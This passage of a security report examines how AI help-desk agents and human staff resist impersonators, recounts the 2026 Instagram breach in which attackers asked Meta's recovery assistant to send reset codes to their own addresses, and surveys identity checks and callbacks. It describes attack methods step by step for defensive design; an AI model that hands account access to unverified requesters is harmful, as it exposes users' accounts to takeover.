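Training the model itself may offer a better balance between resisting attacks and accepting genuine requests. He and colleagues trained the small Qwen3-8B on simulated attacks, rewarding it for checking claims and penalizing it for dangerous actions. The attacks' success rate fell from 84.3% to 38.8%, and the trained model refused only 5% of genuine requests. The researchers trained and tested it in the same simulator, although on different tasks, so the benefit in a real company could be smaller. An agent that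 still gives in to more than a third of attacks also needs checks that do not depend on its judgment.

### Whether agents do worse than staff

The evidence does not show that AI agents are generally better or worse than staff at resisting impersonators. Results for agents vary as widely as those for people.

| Test | What the agents faced | Attempts | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, Chinese | Impersonators seeking money or information | 160 per model | 16.9% to 84.3% |
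| He and colleagues, English | Impersonators seeking money or information | 160 per model | 38.8% to 94.4% |
| Wei and colleagues | Emails from apparently trusted senders | 40 cases per model, each run three times | 45% to 75% |
| Nakash and colleagues | Customers avoiding authentication | 120 per model | 2.5% to 31.7% |
| Aleksandrov and colleagues | Two false support requests and one genuine one | Five per task and model | 16.9% on average |
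| Meyer and colleagues | A claim to be a branch manager | 33 calls | 0% |
| Meyer and colleagues | Questions about which detail was wrong | 33 calls | 61% |

Whether people or agents seem easier to deceive depends on which figures are compared. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) compares failure rates of about 9% to 20% for people in phishing simulations with rates above 97% for email agents. But those agents were following instructions that the researchers had optimized to make them fail. A comparable test of people would use employees whose manager had given them instructions designed to make them fail.

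None of the tests in the table gave human workers the same requests, facts and permissions as the agents. Some met other conditions for a fair comparison. He and colleagues recorded what the agents did and included honest requests, but ran each attack scenario only once per model. Aleksandrov and colleagues repeated each task, but their identity tests used only two false stories.

The bank agents had a perfect record against false branch managers, while the phone carriers had a 78% failure rate against SIM-swap callers. This difference does not show that agents would do better under the carriers' rules, because most of the successful SIM-swap callers passed the carriers' own checks.

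AI agents with access to money or accounts have given in to ordinary pretexts often enough that a company should not make their judgment the only safeguard. The same is true of people, so a company can add other safeguards without knowing whether agents or people are easier to fool.

### Many tests and shared weaknesses

A company can test an agent far more thoroughly than it can test its help-desk staff. Employees tire of simulated attacks and start to expect them, but a company can run thousands of test calls on an agent before customers use it. In the bank test by Meyer and colleagues, the agent's side of a call cost about 2 to 21 cents for the ten systems with a published estimate. At those prices, 3,000 calls would cost roughly $50 to $620, excluding the simulated caller and some hosting costs.

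If an agent refused a pretext in all 3,000 calls, the company could be 95% confident that the pretext's true success rate was below about 0.1%. This result would apply only to that pretext and that version of the agent.

Criminals can rehearse too, if they can get the same model. Unlike a failed call to a real help desk, a failed attempt on a private copy doesn't risk alerting anyone. Tan and colleagues used software to adapt emails to particular agents, which shows that much of this rehearsal can be automated.

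A simplified example shows why shared weaknesses matter. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a help desk with a 2% chance of giving in to a particular pretext. If the desks respond independently, the pretext will work at about 20 of them. If they all use identical agents that always respond the same way, it will work at all 1,000 or at none. The average is still 20, but a criminal who tries 50 different pretexts on a private copy of the agent has about a 64% chance of finding one that works, and can then use it everywhere.

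Real agents vary, even when they run on the same model. Six of the voice systems in the electricity test used GPT-4.1 mini, but they completed between 17.3% and 36.4% of calls. Wei and colleagues found that emails succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 45.0% of cases on OpenClaw and 62.5% on Nanobot, another agent framework. A criminal may also not know what instructions and permissions a company has added. A pretext that works on a private copy may therefore fail against the company's agent.

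Still, some weaknesses appear in more than one model. Varonis found that both models it tested were susceptible to people posing as colleagues. In the bank test, all 11 systems failed every call in four of the 100 scenarios, though six of the systems used the same model.

The software around the model can also be the shared weakness. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of several agent frameworks, the ready-made software that developers use to connect models to tools. By default, the frameworks all controlled whether an agent could use a refund tool, but not whether a particular refund, with its amount and recipient, was allowed. A company that builds on such a framework has this gap unless it adds its own check, even if it switches to a model that is harder to deceive.

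Sharing also helps defenders. Once a developer fixes a weakness, one update can protect every company that installs it, whereas each help desk has to train its own workers and then train replacements as they leave. The harm from a shared weakness therefore depends heavily on whether a defender or a criminal finds it first, and on how quickly companies install the fix.

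## The 2026 Instagram breach through an AI account-recovery assistant

In the Instagram breach of spring 2026, criminals were the first to find the shared weakness. Meta, which owns Instagram, used an AI assistant in account recovery, and the criminals used it to get into other people's accounts. The breach is the closest known counterpart to a help-desk reset handled by an AI system instead of a person.

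### What Meta had asked the assistant to do

Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) announced a test of the assistant on Facebook that December. It also described changes to account recovery, including better recognition of a user's familiar devices and locations, and an optional selfie video to prove identity.

Meta released the assistant on both services in March (Meta, 2026). It typically answered in under five seconds and could carry out some requests itself, including password resets on Facebook. Meta had also begun offering it to people who could not log in to Facebook or Instagram, in "select cases in the US and Canada". These users are the hardest to help safely because they have not proved who they are by logging in.

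In a *Class Action Complaint* (2024), users who had lost accounts to hackers alleged that Meta's mass layoffs in late 2022 and early 2023 had gutted its support staff and left these users without help. An assistant that answers in seconds at any hour is an obvious remedy, but it answers impostors just as quickly.

### How outsiders took the accounts

The best description of the method comes from a video posted on Telegram by pro-Iranian hackers and summarized by Krebs on Security (2026). The attacker used a VPN to appear to be near the target's home, requested a password reset, then opened a chat with the assistant and asked it to link a new email address to the account. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the code let the attacker set a new password. According to The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot*, TechCrunch verified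 that the code had reached the hacker's mailbox.

The one-time code proved only that the person in the chat could read a mailbox they had just named, though it made the exchange look like an identity check. If the assistant had sent the code to the address already on the account, the same step would have been reasonable evidence of ownership.

The VPN also weakened the location check. A familiar location counts in a user's favor, but an outsider who knows roughly where the user lives can use a VPN to appear to be there. In March, Meta had described an early test in which AI prevented a takeover by noticing a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. An attacker who appears to be in the user's town would not trigger the first of those signals. Meta has not said whether that system was monitoring Instagram recoveries.

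Some attackers wanted short usernames, which collectors buy, and others defaced well-known accounts. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* linked the method to takeovers of accounts belonging to the Obama White House, the cosmetics chain Sephora and the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force. Meta confirmed that someone had hacked the Obama White House account but disputed that the hacker had used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

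### Up to 20,225 people in six weeks

Meta reported 20,225 affected people, 30 of them in Maine, according to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). The company dated the breach to April 17, 2026 and its discovery to May 31, 44 days later. That averages about 460 accounts a day, although the true pace was probably uneven, because instructions spread widely on Telegram only at the end of May.

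The total of 20,225 is a maximum because some of the people counted may have been genuine owners recovering their own accounts. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that the company counted users whose password someone had reset through the tool, who did not have two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an unauthorized party had likely entered. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, gives the figure as "at least 20,225", which presents the maximum as a minimum.

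The figure leaves out users whose password an attacker changed but whose second factor then kept the attacker out. Their messages stayed private, but their password may have stopped working, so the figure is not a maximum for every kind of harm.

The starting date is also somewhat uncertain. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, wrote that the flaw had existed for several months, based on Telegram messages 404 Media reviewed. Meta's date is better evidence of when the takeovers began, since the company can examine its own records. But a few people could have known about the flaw before anyone used it on a scale Meta could trace.

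### Two-factor authentication and the faked videos

Early reports disagreed about whether two-factor authentication (2FA), which is MFA with two proofs, protected users. CPO Magazine reported that some victims believed the assistant had bypassed 2FA. Tangermann wrote that changing the email address let the hackers complete 2FA. But Krebs on Security reported that the hackers said their method had failed on every account with MFA. Meta also told Nebraska that an attacker could log in only if the owner had not enabled 2FA.

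The hackers and Meta had little reason to coordinate their stories, so their agreement is fairly good evidence. Distinguishing the reset from the login also helps reconcile the reports. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* notes that attackers could request a reset even for an account with 2FA. The owner of such an account might have received alarming messages, found the password changed, and reasonably concluded that 2FA had failed. Some reporters may also have mistaken the emailed code for the second factor. Meta's total would exclude any cases where 2FA did fail, because the company counted only accounts without it.

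Two-factor authentication worked here because software enforced it at login. If the Instagram assistant had been able to replace the second factor, it could have undone this protection, as the help desks in the hospital attacks did by enrolling new devices.

The evidence that attackers used faked video is much weaker. A note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, includes it in the attack. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high profile Instagram accounts* attributes the claim to one blog, The CyberSec Guru, and limits it to cases where Meta's automated identity check appeared. In those cases, attackers supposedly used AI to turn the victim's public photos into a selfie video. This is possible, since Meta did accept selfie videos, but neither Krebs on Security's description of the hackers' own video nor Meta's letter includes this step. Some attackers may have used faked video,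 but this is unconfirmed, and the basic method worked without it.

### Did anyone persuade the assistant?

Most press accounts describe the assistant as having been tricked. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as eager to help as human support staff and as vulnerable to "persuasion and trickery". Meta, however, wrote to the attorneys general that the tool "functioned as intended" but that a bug in "a separate code path" kept the system from properly checking whether the requester's email address matched the one on the account. As a result, the system sent a reset link to an unknown address instead of rejecting it.

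The attackers' words support Meta's explanation. In the exchange that 404 Media published, the attacker gave the username and a new address, asked the assistant to link them and promised to send the code. The attacker didn't mention a broken phone or an emergency, or claim any rank, whereas the false colleagues in Varonis's test gave a story. In *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, Willison (2026) thought the attack hardly counted even as prompt injection.

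The lack of a working address check explains the breach better than persuasion does. If the check had worked, the reset link could not have gone to the attacker's mailbox, even if the assistant had believed everything it read. A more suspicious assistant might have stopped some attackers without the check, but they could have tried again with a better story. It would also have had little basis for telling impostors from honest users who have lost an old mailbox, since both make the same request in much the same words.

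Even so, "functioned as intended" is too generous. Meta designed the assistant to accept a reset address from the person in the chat, so the account's protection depended on one comparison elsewhere in the code. Relying on software for that comparison was sound in principle, but nobody appears to have tested whether the assistant's requests went through it. The most basic test, asking for a reset to an unknown address, would have exposed the bug.

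The press reports also differ from Meta's description in saying that the assistant added a new email address to the account. Meta described only a link sent to an address not previously associated with the account. The difference matters for the repair because, if the assistant added the address first, a later check against the addresses on the account could have approved the attacker's. The check has to use an address that was on the account before the conversation began.

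Meta was describing its own code, and an ordinary bug is less embarrassing for the company than an AI product that is easily fooled. But Meta gave this explanation in formal notices to state authorities, which carry more weight than a press comment. Meta does not say in the letter whether the bug existed before the assistant. If it did, a human worker using the same recovery system could also have sent links to the wrong people.

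Staff at two phone carriers sometimes moved a number for a caller who had not given a single correct answer, which is evidence against The Next Web's argument that a human agent would have verified the requester as a matter of course. But a human "might eventually notice something isn’t right", said Tomas Stamulis of the security company Surfshark, quoted in TechRound's *Hackers Tricked Instagram’s AI To Leak Your Log In Details*. Workers who kept receiving the same odd request might mention it to one another, and that could have shortened the six weeks.

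### Comparison with the Clorox allegations

The Instagram breach resembles the Clorox case, in which Clorox alleges that Cognizant's staff skipped the required identity check. Both companies had a rule that would have stopped the impersonator, but the reset went through anyway.

| | Clorox (as alleged) | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Check that should have applied | Verification of the caller through MyID | A match between the email address given and the one on the account |
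| Why it did not stop the reset | Contractor's workers skipped it | Meta's code did not carry it out properly |
| Known reach | One company's network | Up to 20,225 people's accounts |
| What a repair involves | Changing how many workers behave, or locking the reset tool | Correcting the code once |

Responsibility is clearer here than in the dispute between Clorox and Cognizant, because Meta ran the assistant, the recovery code and the accounts, and no employee had to ignore an instruction for the attack to work.

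The number of victims differs mainly because the checks failed in different ways. A caller to Cognizant needed a careless worker each time, whereas the same request to Instagram's assistant could work on account after account, and anyone who saw the video could copy it. But each Instagram victim probably suffered much less harm. A typical user risked having private messages exposed and losing a username, while Clorox is claiming $380 million.

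Discovery times are easier to compare between Meta and the British retailers. Co-op's systems raised an alert within minutes of the first misuse, and Marks & Spencer noticed its intruders after two days, while Meta took 44 days. Intruders in a company network have to move around and copy files, which security staff look for, whereas a stolen Instagram account can look like an ordinary successful recovery. Each victim could see that something was wrong, but only with one account.

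That makes it important for victims to be able to reach someone who can connect their reports. Clorox was a large customer with its own IT staff and a contract to enforce, but Instagram users told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human. One wrote on X of spending six hours looking for human support while Meta's AI gave them four broken links, according to CPO Magazine. Jane Wong, a security researcher who had worked at Meta, got back into her account within minutes, TechRound reports. These are individual stories, and unhappy users are more likely to post them. But the complaint continued beyond this breach. In July, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that users whom Meta had banned by mistake could often appeal only to more AI.

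### Repairs and what has happened since

Meta told Nebraska that on the day it identified the attacks, it disabled the recovery tool, removed the faulty code path and canceled the reset links that had come from it. It put every potentially affected account behind a security checkpoint that required anyone using the account to authenticate again, and told users to choose new passwords. None of the repairs Meta listed involved retraining the assistant or giving it new instructions, which is consistent with Meta's view of the cause.

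It is less clear when the attacks stopped. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said on June 1 that the company had fixed the problem. According to The Next Web, more users reported losing access the next day, and members of the Telegram channels said the method still worked. Some of those users may have been locked out by Meta's own checkpoint, or may have only then noticed an earlier takeover. The Telegram members were advertising stolen usernames, so their claims are poor evidence.

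Meta began sending security warnings in the first days of June. According to its filing in Maine, the date for notifying users was June 19, and the company did not offer identity-theft protection.

Meta promised that, before relaunching the tool, it would correct the address check so that it runs before any reset begins, and would review similar recovery processes on its other services. It is unclear whether the Instagram tool has returned. Meta's product page in November 2026 still advertised password resets and help for locked-out users in some American and Canadian cases, and did not mention the breach. The page described the assistant's actions as available on Facebook and "coming soon to Instagram". It is also unclear whether any regulator has acted on Meta's notices or any victim has sued over the breach; the 2024 class action concerns earlier hacks.

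The promised check would have stopped the attack in the Telegram video. It would also block genuine users who have lost access to the email address on file, and Meta has not explained what other proof the assistant could accept from them.

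## Identity checks before an account is reset

The proofs of identity a help desk can ask for differ mainly in how easily an outsider can copy or obtain them. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes Mandiant's view that the core weakness is a help desk without "robust, non-transferable identity verification". An employee number is transferable because anyone who learns it can recite it, whereas a phone the employee carries is much harder to transfer to an outsider.

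The table lists the checks roughly from weakest to strongest. The order depends on how people use them. For example, a recovery code is weaker than a video call if it is saved in a mailbox that an intruder can read.

| Check | What an impersonator needs | Honest users who fail it | Can software require it before a reset? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | The answers | Those who forget an answer | Yes, but leaked answers pass |
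| Identity document on video | A matching face and document | Those without a camera or document | Yes, if a separate service or reviewer supplies the result |
| Manager's approval | A deceived manager, or the manager's login | Those whose manager is away | Yes, if the manager logs in to approve |
| Code or prompt to a registered device | The device or phone number, or a deceived employee | Those who have lost the device | Yes |
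| Saved recovery code | The code | Those who lost it or never saved it | Yes |
| Visit in person | Someone willing to appear with a convincing document | Those who live far away | Only as a record of a person's decision |

### Knowledge questions

The fourth revision of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) bans knowledge questions as a way to verify identity, so a right answer does not establish who is calling. The guidelines still let services use such questions in their fraud controls, where a wrong answer can be a reason to look more closely. NIST writes the guidelines for US federal agencies, and other organizations can choose to follow them.

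For years, investigators had seen impostors answer help desks' identity questions correctly. According to Mandiant's *Why Are You Texting Me?* (2023), members of the group now known as Scattered Spider supplied the usernames, employee numbers and other personal details that help desks asked for. The July 2025 update of the FBI's *Scattered Spider* (2023), a joint advisory with the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in three other countries, describes how the callers prepare. They first call to learn what a password reset requires, then call employees and help desks to collect those details, and only afterwards ask for the reset.

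This preparation also makes questions about internal matters less reliable as identity checks. Mandiant's *Defending Against UNC3944* (2025) advised against relying on dates of birth or the last four digits of a Social Security number, but still suggested using "internal-only knowledge". By January 2026, Mandiant's *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026) told help desks to reject any request supported only by an employee number, a Social Security number or a manager's name, because the criminal group ShinyHunters already had such data from earlier breaches.

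Suppose an AI agent asks a company's identity questions and never skips one, gives a hint or accepts a nearly correct answer. This would fix the problem at the phone carriers whose staff moved numbers for callers who had answered nothing correctly, but it would not have helped Co-op, whose attackers knew the answers. If an impersonator and the real employee type the same five answers, a rule that considers only the answers must accept both or reject both. The impersonator may even do better, because an employee can forget a start date that the impersonator has in a file.

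Software can at least avoid helping a caller correct a wrong answer. NIST requires services to prevent applicants who fail a check from working out which of their details were correct. The identity tool in Meyer and colleagues' electricity test did this.

Some workers also listen for signs that the caller is lying. Mandiant noticed that impersonators often asked the worker to repeat a question and then paused for a long time, probably to search their notes. An alert worker can use this sign, but honest employees also pause while they look for a badge. A company can tell an AI agent to watch for hesitation, but the decision to reset the account would then depend on the agent's opinion. A familiar voice is also unreliable evidence, because attackers clone executives' voices from keynotes and earnings calls and use them on help desks, as McWalters (2026) reports in *How to stop AI voice clones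 from bypassing your security perimeter*.

### Documents and video

In 2023, Mandiant called video verification "extremely effective". The help-desk worker compares the caller's face with a photo in the personnel or badge system and asks to see an identity document. In the stricter 2026 version, the caller holds a government ID next to their face on a live call, and the worker checks that the face matches the photo and the name matches the company's records. Mandiant now combines this with a manager's approval and a call back to a known number, and describes the video check as a temporary measure for periods of heightened risk.

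An impersonator needs a suitable document and a live face that matches it. A recording like the one that fooled Arup's employee could not hold up a card when asked, but a live imitation might. According to a NIST presentation, the fourth revision adds protections against deepfakes and "injection", in which an attacker feeds prepared video into the software in place of the camera's picture.

The video check is also weaker if the caller can avoid it. Guidance from Google Cloud, which owns Mandiant, lets a caller who cannot join a video call send a selfie with a photo ID and a piece of paper showing the date and time. A still image is easier to fake than a live conversation, and an impersonator can get this option by claiming that their camera is broken. Mandiant's 2026 advice instead requires another strong check, which may be an in-person visit.

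An AI agent could check the video, but the decision would then depend on its judgment of material the impersonator supplied. A better design has a separate identity service compare the faces and report the result directly to the reset tool. NIST permits automated document checks and facial comparison, so no human worker has to be on the call. Requiring a pass before the reset ensures that the comparison took place, but the result can still be wrong because it is based on an estimate of how closely two faces match.

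An identity check takes a minute for an honest user who has forgotten a password and can hold up a driver's license. It is harder for a user whose bag was stolen, because the license may be gone along with the phone.

### A manager's word

Under Mandiant's rule, the employee's known manager must approve the reset through a separate channel. The impersonator then has to deceive a second person, who may know that the employee is in the next room. But a busy manager may approve without asking the employee. In the 2004 test calls to IRS staff, some employees who had hesitated complied after their managers told them to go ahead.

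An agent can use this check if the manager logs in and approves that particular reset. A caller's statement that the manager has agreed is only another claim, even if the caller forwards a supporting email. The employee has to wait for the manager, which could take minutes, or most of a day if the manager is on a long flight.

The companion volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which covers logins and account recovery, has a similar method for services whose users have no manager. A user names trusted contacts in advance, and the service sends one of them a recovery code to pass on. NIST allows an extra 24 hours for this. The contact has to judge whether the person asking for the code is really the user, but is better placed to do so than a help-desk worker who has never met the user.

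### Codes, devices and saved codes

A service can also send a code to a phone number or address that the user registered earlier. NIST requires the code to have at least six random digits and the service to limit failed attempts. The code can last at most 10 minutes if sent by text or voice call, 24 hours if sent by email, and 21 days if sent by post within the contiguous United States. The user must confirm any new recovery address before the service relies on it. The service must also know that the account holder is adding it, since Instagram's attackers could read mail at the addresses they supplied and so could have confirmed them.

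An impersonator can get the code by taking over the phone number or mailbox that receives it, but asking for the code may be easier. The FBI describes callers who posed as IT staff and persuaded employees to share their one-time codes. Others sent repeated login prompts until the employee pressed "Accept".

Confirming a request with a cryptographic key stored on the employee's registered device is more secure than using a texted code. An attacker who moves the employee's phone number to another SIM card receives the texted codes but does not get the key. The employee also has no code to read aloud to an attacker, but can still approve a false request.

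A saved recovery code is a long random string that the user prints or writes down when opening the account. NIST requires at least 64 random bits, or about 18 billion billion possibilities. The service stores only a scrambled version of the code, accepts the code once and then issues a new one. An impersonator must find the paper or persuade the user to read out the code. This check suits an agent particularly well because the user can enter the code on a separate page, so the agent never has to see or assess it.

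The drawback is that people lose the paper their code is written on, and many never save the code at all. Some services accept that these users may be locked out permanently. IDPro, an association for identity-management professionals, gives the example of Reddit, where a user who has lost the password, the MFA devices and the backup codes loses the account "without recourse".

### Appearing in person

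A visit to an office requires the impersonator, or an accomplice, to show their face and a document to someone who can call security. One caller can try 50 help desks in a week from another continent, far more than they could visit in person. IDPro likewise says that physical checks are not free of fraud, but that attackers cannot repeat the fraud on the scale of an online attack.

For its highest level of identity assurance, NIST requires an on-site session with a trained person and the collection of a biometric, such as a facial image or fingerprint. If a user at that level loses the strongest kind of login, the service must check the person against the original biometric.

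An agent cannot meet an employee in person, but a receptionist can check the employee's face and badge and record the check in the company's system. The reset tool can be set to run only if that record exists. Someone must still judge whether the employee is genuine, but that person is now the receptionist, who sees the employee face to face and is hard for the caller to reach. An employee who works from home 500 miles away may lose a day's work and have to buy a train ticket to make the visit.

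### NIST's rules for account recovery

NIST does not let one recovery code restore an account protected by two factors. The service must require one of the following:

- two recovery codes obtained by different methods, such as one on paper and one sent by email
- one recovery code and a login factor that still works
- a repeat of the identity check from when the user opened the account, if there was one

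The first option protects a user when an intruder can read their email, because the intruder would have the emailed code but not the paper one. NIST does not count it as recovery when a user has forgotten their password but can still log in another way. It therefore advises services to encourage users to keep at least two separate ways to log in.

NIST also requires services to notify the user of every recovery. Services must support at least two notification addresses and send the notice to all of them, except that postal addresses need a notice only in certain cases, such as when the only other address is the one that received the recovery code. An intruder who controls a single mailbox therefore cannot easily hide the reset. Software can send these notices automatically, so the help-desk worker or agent does not have to remember to do it.

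In one looser provision, NIST lets a service add its own recovery method, such as a conversation with a representative, if the service bases the method on a risk analysis and documents it. An AI recovery assistant could qualify under this provision, and its safety would then depend on how seriously the company took the analysis.

### What official advice tells help desks

The FBI's joint advisory on Scattered Spider explains in detail how callers impersonate employees, but it does not name an identity check for help desks to use. Its recommendations concentrate on other defenses: phishing-resistant MFA, control over which programs can run, offline backups and monitoring for suspicious logins. For further steps, it refers readers to a blog post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

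*Incidents impacting retailers*, a post Ellison and Whitehouse published in May 2025, soon after the attacks on Co-op and Marks & Spencer, urges organizations to review how their help desks authenticate staff before resetting passwords, especially for accounts with high privileges. It does not prescribe a method. *Attack on the helpdesk*, from New Zealand's cybersecurity agency, NCSC NZ, goes slightly further by recommending clear criteria for what a caller must provide before a reset and what to do when they cannot provide it.

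The British advice to review the process is so general that a company could keep its security questions and reasonably claim to have followed it. General wording does suit advice for organizations of every size, since a small firm where everyone knows everyone needs a different procedure from a bank. But it is too vague for the developer of an AI agent to implement. A developer can write NIST's requirement for two codes from different methods into the reset tool as a condition, and can do the same with most of Mandiant's rules once the company has decided who supplies the result of each check.

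During an attack, Mandiant recommends restricting self-service password resets, pausing the registration of new MFA devices, and sending all resets through a rigorous manual check. To follow this advice, a company whose help desk is an AI agent would need a way to turn off the agent's ability to reset accounts at short notice, and enough trained staff to take over.

### A reset tool that requires a registered device

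Imagine a company whose AI help-desk agent can request a password reset but cannot carry one out. When the agent submits a username, the reset tool sends a prompt to the devices that were on the account before the conversation began. The prompt shows the action and the time of the request. If the employee unlocks a device and approves, the device signs the approval with its key. The tool checks the signature, confirms that the approval is for this account and this request, and accepts it only once, within 10 minutes. The agent cannot add a device, choose where the prompt goes or create an approval itself.

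Maria has forgotten her password after a vacation. She tells the agent, a prompt appears on her phone, and she approves it. This takes about a minute, and she doesn't have to remember her employee number.

An impersonator then contacts the agent as Maria. The impersonator knows her manager's name, her start date and her current project, and convinces the agent that there is an emergency. The agent submits the request, but the prompt goes to Maria's phone. She did not ask for a reset, so she declines it, and the tool does nothing. If she is asleep, the request expires.

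The impersonator's best remaining option is to phone Maria, pose as IT support and ask her to approve the prompt. The tool can make this harder by limiting the number of prompts and stating plainly that approval will let someone set a new password. The call could still work, because Maria now has to judge the caller's story herself. Unlike the help desk, though, she knows whether she is locked out.

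Tom really has left his bag on a train, with his phone, laptop and security key inside. The agent submits his request, and the prompt appears on his locked phone in the lost-property office. After 10 minutes the request expires, as the impersonator's did. In both cases, the tool shows only that nobody confirmed the request. Without another check, either Tom stays locked out or somebody makes an exception.

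### Strict recovery and the people it locks out

Tom's case is the main argument against strict recovery. A company that refuses people like him may do more harm on an ordinary day than an impersonator would. Reddit's rule shows that some services knowingly accept permanent lockouts. NIST concedes that recovery is usually less convenient than logging in and may involve long waits. It also tells services to offer several kinds of proof, because people differ in the documents and technology they have.

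None of this advice includes an estimate of how many honest people strict checks turn away. Tracking failure rates and the time taken to resolve complaints, as the NIST presentation suggests, would help a company find out. A company without these figures will mostly rely on angry users to report lockouts and on investigators to find wrong resets.

One compromise is to reserve the strictest checks for powerful accounts. Mandiant recommends them for at least these accounts, and Ellison and Whitehouse single them out too. But a lenient reset for a junior employee can give intruders the details for an attack on an administrator. According to The Stack, intruders can start with a basic user's login, search internal documents, and then make a second, better-informed attempt.

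Employers can also check identity more easily than public websites can. Tom's company has his photo, his manager and perhaps an office he can visit. A social network may never have checked who its users are, so it has no earlier check to repeat. NIST allows such services to use only recovery codes and recovery contacts. A user who has none of these and no longer controls the registered email address may have no safe way to recover the account, whether a person or an AI agent handles the request.

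### Who decides on exceptions

Preparation reduces the number of exceptions. If Tom had kept a spare security key at home, he could have approved the reset himself. NIST describes a "trusted referee" for people who cannot meet the normal requirements for proving their identity. The referee is specially trained to weigh the risk in unusual cases, and must receive a summary of what went wrong if the applicant has failed an automated fraud check. This leaves the judgment to a few trained people instead of everyone who answers the phone.

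Having a referee review only the requests that the registered-device check can't settle takes little staff time. Suppose, for illustration, that a company receives 1,000 reset requests a month, including 20 from honest people who have lost every device and two from impersonators. If the device check settles the other 978, the referee sees 22 cases. Spending half an hour on each takes 11 hours a month, compared with 500 hours for all 1,000 requests. It is also easier for the referee to stay suspicious when one case in 11 is false than when one in 500 is.

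By the same arithmetic, impersonators will target the exception, because a lost bag is as easy to claim as a broken phone. The referee therefore needs a different kind of proof from the device check, such as Tom appearing in person at an office. Granting the exception because the referee is more sympathetic would bring back the original weakness.

An AI agent can still help Tom by opening the case, collecting documents and booking the appointment. It could also suspend his missing devices on weaker evidence than a reset would require. NIST asks for only one login factor to report a lost device, and considers it usually worse to leave a compromised device active than to disable one by mistake. A false report could lock out a real employee for a while, but it would not let the impersonator in. The agent should have no command for granting the exception, because a caller who talked it into using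 that command would not need Maria's phone.

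## Calling back and confirming through a second channel

The reset tool in Maria's example sends its prompt to a device already on her account, wherever the request came from. Finance departments have long used a manual version of this check, the callback. Before paying into a new bank account, a clerk phones the supplier on a number already on file to confirm the change. A help desk can likewise call the employee's registered number before a reset.

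Calling back works even if the clerk doesn't spot the forgery. An email from the supplier's hijacked mailbox passes every technical check, but the real supplier will still say on the phone that its bank account hasn't changed.

### Four steps and what they assume

1. The clerk ends the contact, by hanging up or leaving the email unanswered. This assumes that the request can wait.
2. The clerk looks the person up in a record the requester cannot alter. This assumes that the details were right when someone entered them and that nobody has changed them since. It also assumes that there is a record, which is not the case for a new supplier.
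3. The clerk reaches the person there. This assumes that the real person still controls the phone and will answer it.
4. The clerk confirms the exact action, such as paying all future invoices into the account ending 4417. This assumes that the person who answers knows whether the supplier asked for the change and has the authority to make it.

The last step can fail if the clerk's question is vague. If the clerk asks only whether the supplier has emailed about the invoice, the supplier's accountant may truthfully say yes, because the supplier sent a real email before the false one arrived.

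### What official guidance recommends

Officials agree on confirming changes separately, but they don't always explain where the phone number should come from. An older FBI page told businesses to verify a change of account number with the person making the request, in person or by phone. A clerk could follow that advice by calling a number the criminal had supplied. The FBI's 2024 notice on email fraud was no more specific, recommending "secondary channels". The FBI (2025) was more exact in a warning about callers who claim to work for a bank or company, advising people to ignore the caller ID, hang up, verify the correct number and call it themselves.

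Nacha, the association that writes the rules for direct transfers between American bank accounts, advises companies to confirm a request by a different method from the one it came by, using contact details from their own internal database (Bennett, 2025, *Tips for Originators to Comply with the 2026 Risk Management Rules*). Bennett's example allows the company to contact the supplier by phone or email, but email is a poor choice if an intruder may be reading it. Nacha's 2026 rules require businesses, for the first time, to have procedures for identifying payments that someone may have authorized under false pretenses. The rules don't require callbacks, which Bennett suggests as one of several controls.

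In 2021, the FFIEC, the joint council of American banking regulators, listed "call-backs to a pre-established phone number" among its examples of stronger checks for password resets. Its guidance, *Authentication and Access to Financial Institution Services and Systems*, also recommends stronger authentication when someone changes a phone number or an enrolled device, which protects the record that a callback relies on. Another example, recognizing a customer's voice, has become less reliable because of voice cloning.

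HC3 likewise suggests that hospital help desks call the number on record before resetting a password or enrolling a new device. A callback works well for a forgotten password, but callers who report a broken phone need to prove their identity another way, such as by visiting the office.

### How many companies make callbacks

The Association for Financial Professionals (AFP, 2026) surveyed 465 corporate finance staff in January 2026 and found that 94% of organizations verify transfer requests by calling an authorized contact on a number from official records. Respondents rated this the highest of the survey's eight measures against email fraud, with 63% calling it very effective, compared with 42% for staff training.

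These are finance professionals' opinions of their own controls. They indicate that a company has the rule, but not how often its clerks follow it or how much fraud callbacks prevent. Comparing companies with and without the rule would be difficult because one group would have only about 28 organizations (6% of 465).

One respondent's story shows that having a rule doesn't ensure that staff follow it. Someone posing as a client emailed new bank details, and the accounts department called the number in the email to confirm them. The company kept its money through two accidents. Its system failed to save the new details, so the first payment went to the right account. When the criminal demanded payment again, the company sent a wire, which came back because the criminal's account could not receive wires.

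Baltimore's case was more expensive. A criminal got into a supplier's account in Workday, the city's business software, and persuaded staff to change the bank details, according to Security Boulevard's *Scammer Spoofs a City Supplier, Steals $1.5 Million From Baltimore* (2025). The city's inspector general found that the accounts department lacked procedures for verifying suppliers and was not using the controls the city had set up after investigations in 2019 and 2022.

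### How callbacks fail

J.P. Morgan advises its business customers to make callbacks and warns them not to count a call from the supplier as one. A criminal who has been reading the supplier's mail may know that the company will want to talk to someone, and can phone first. Baltimore received such a call in an earlier fraud. In January 2021, after a bank had returned one payment as fraudulent, the criminal asked the city to switch the supplier to yet another account. Someone claiming to be the supplier's chief financial officer also phoned to discuss the change. Two days later the city paid $376,213, CBS News reported.

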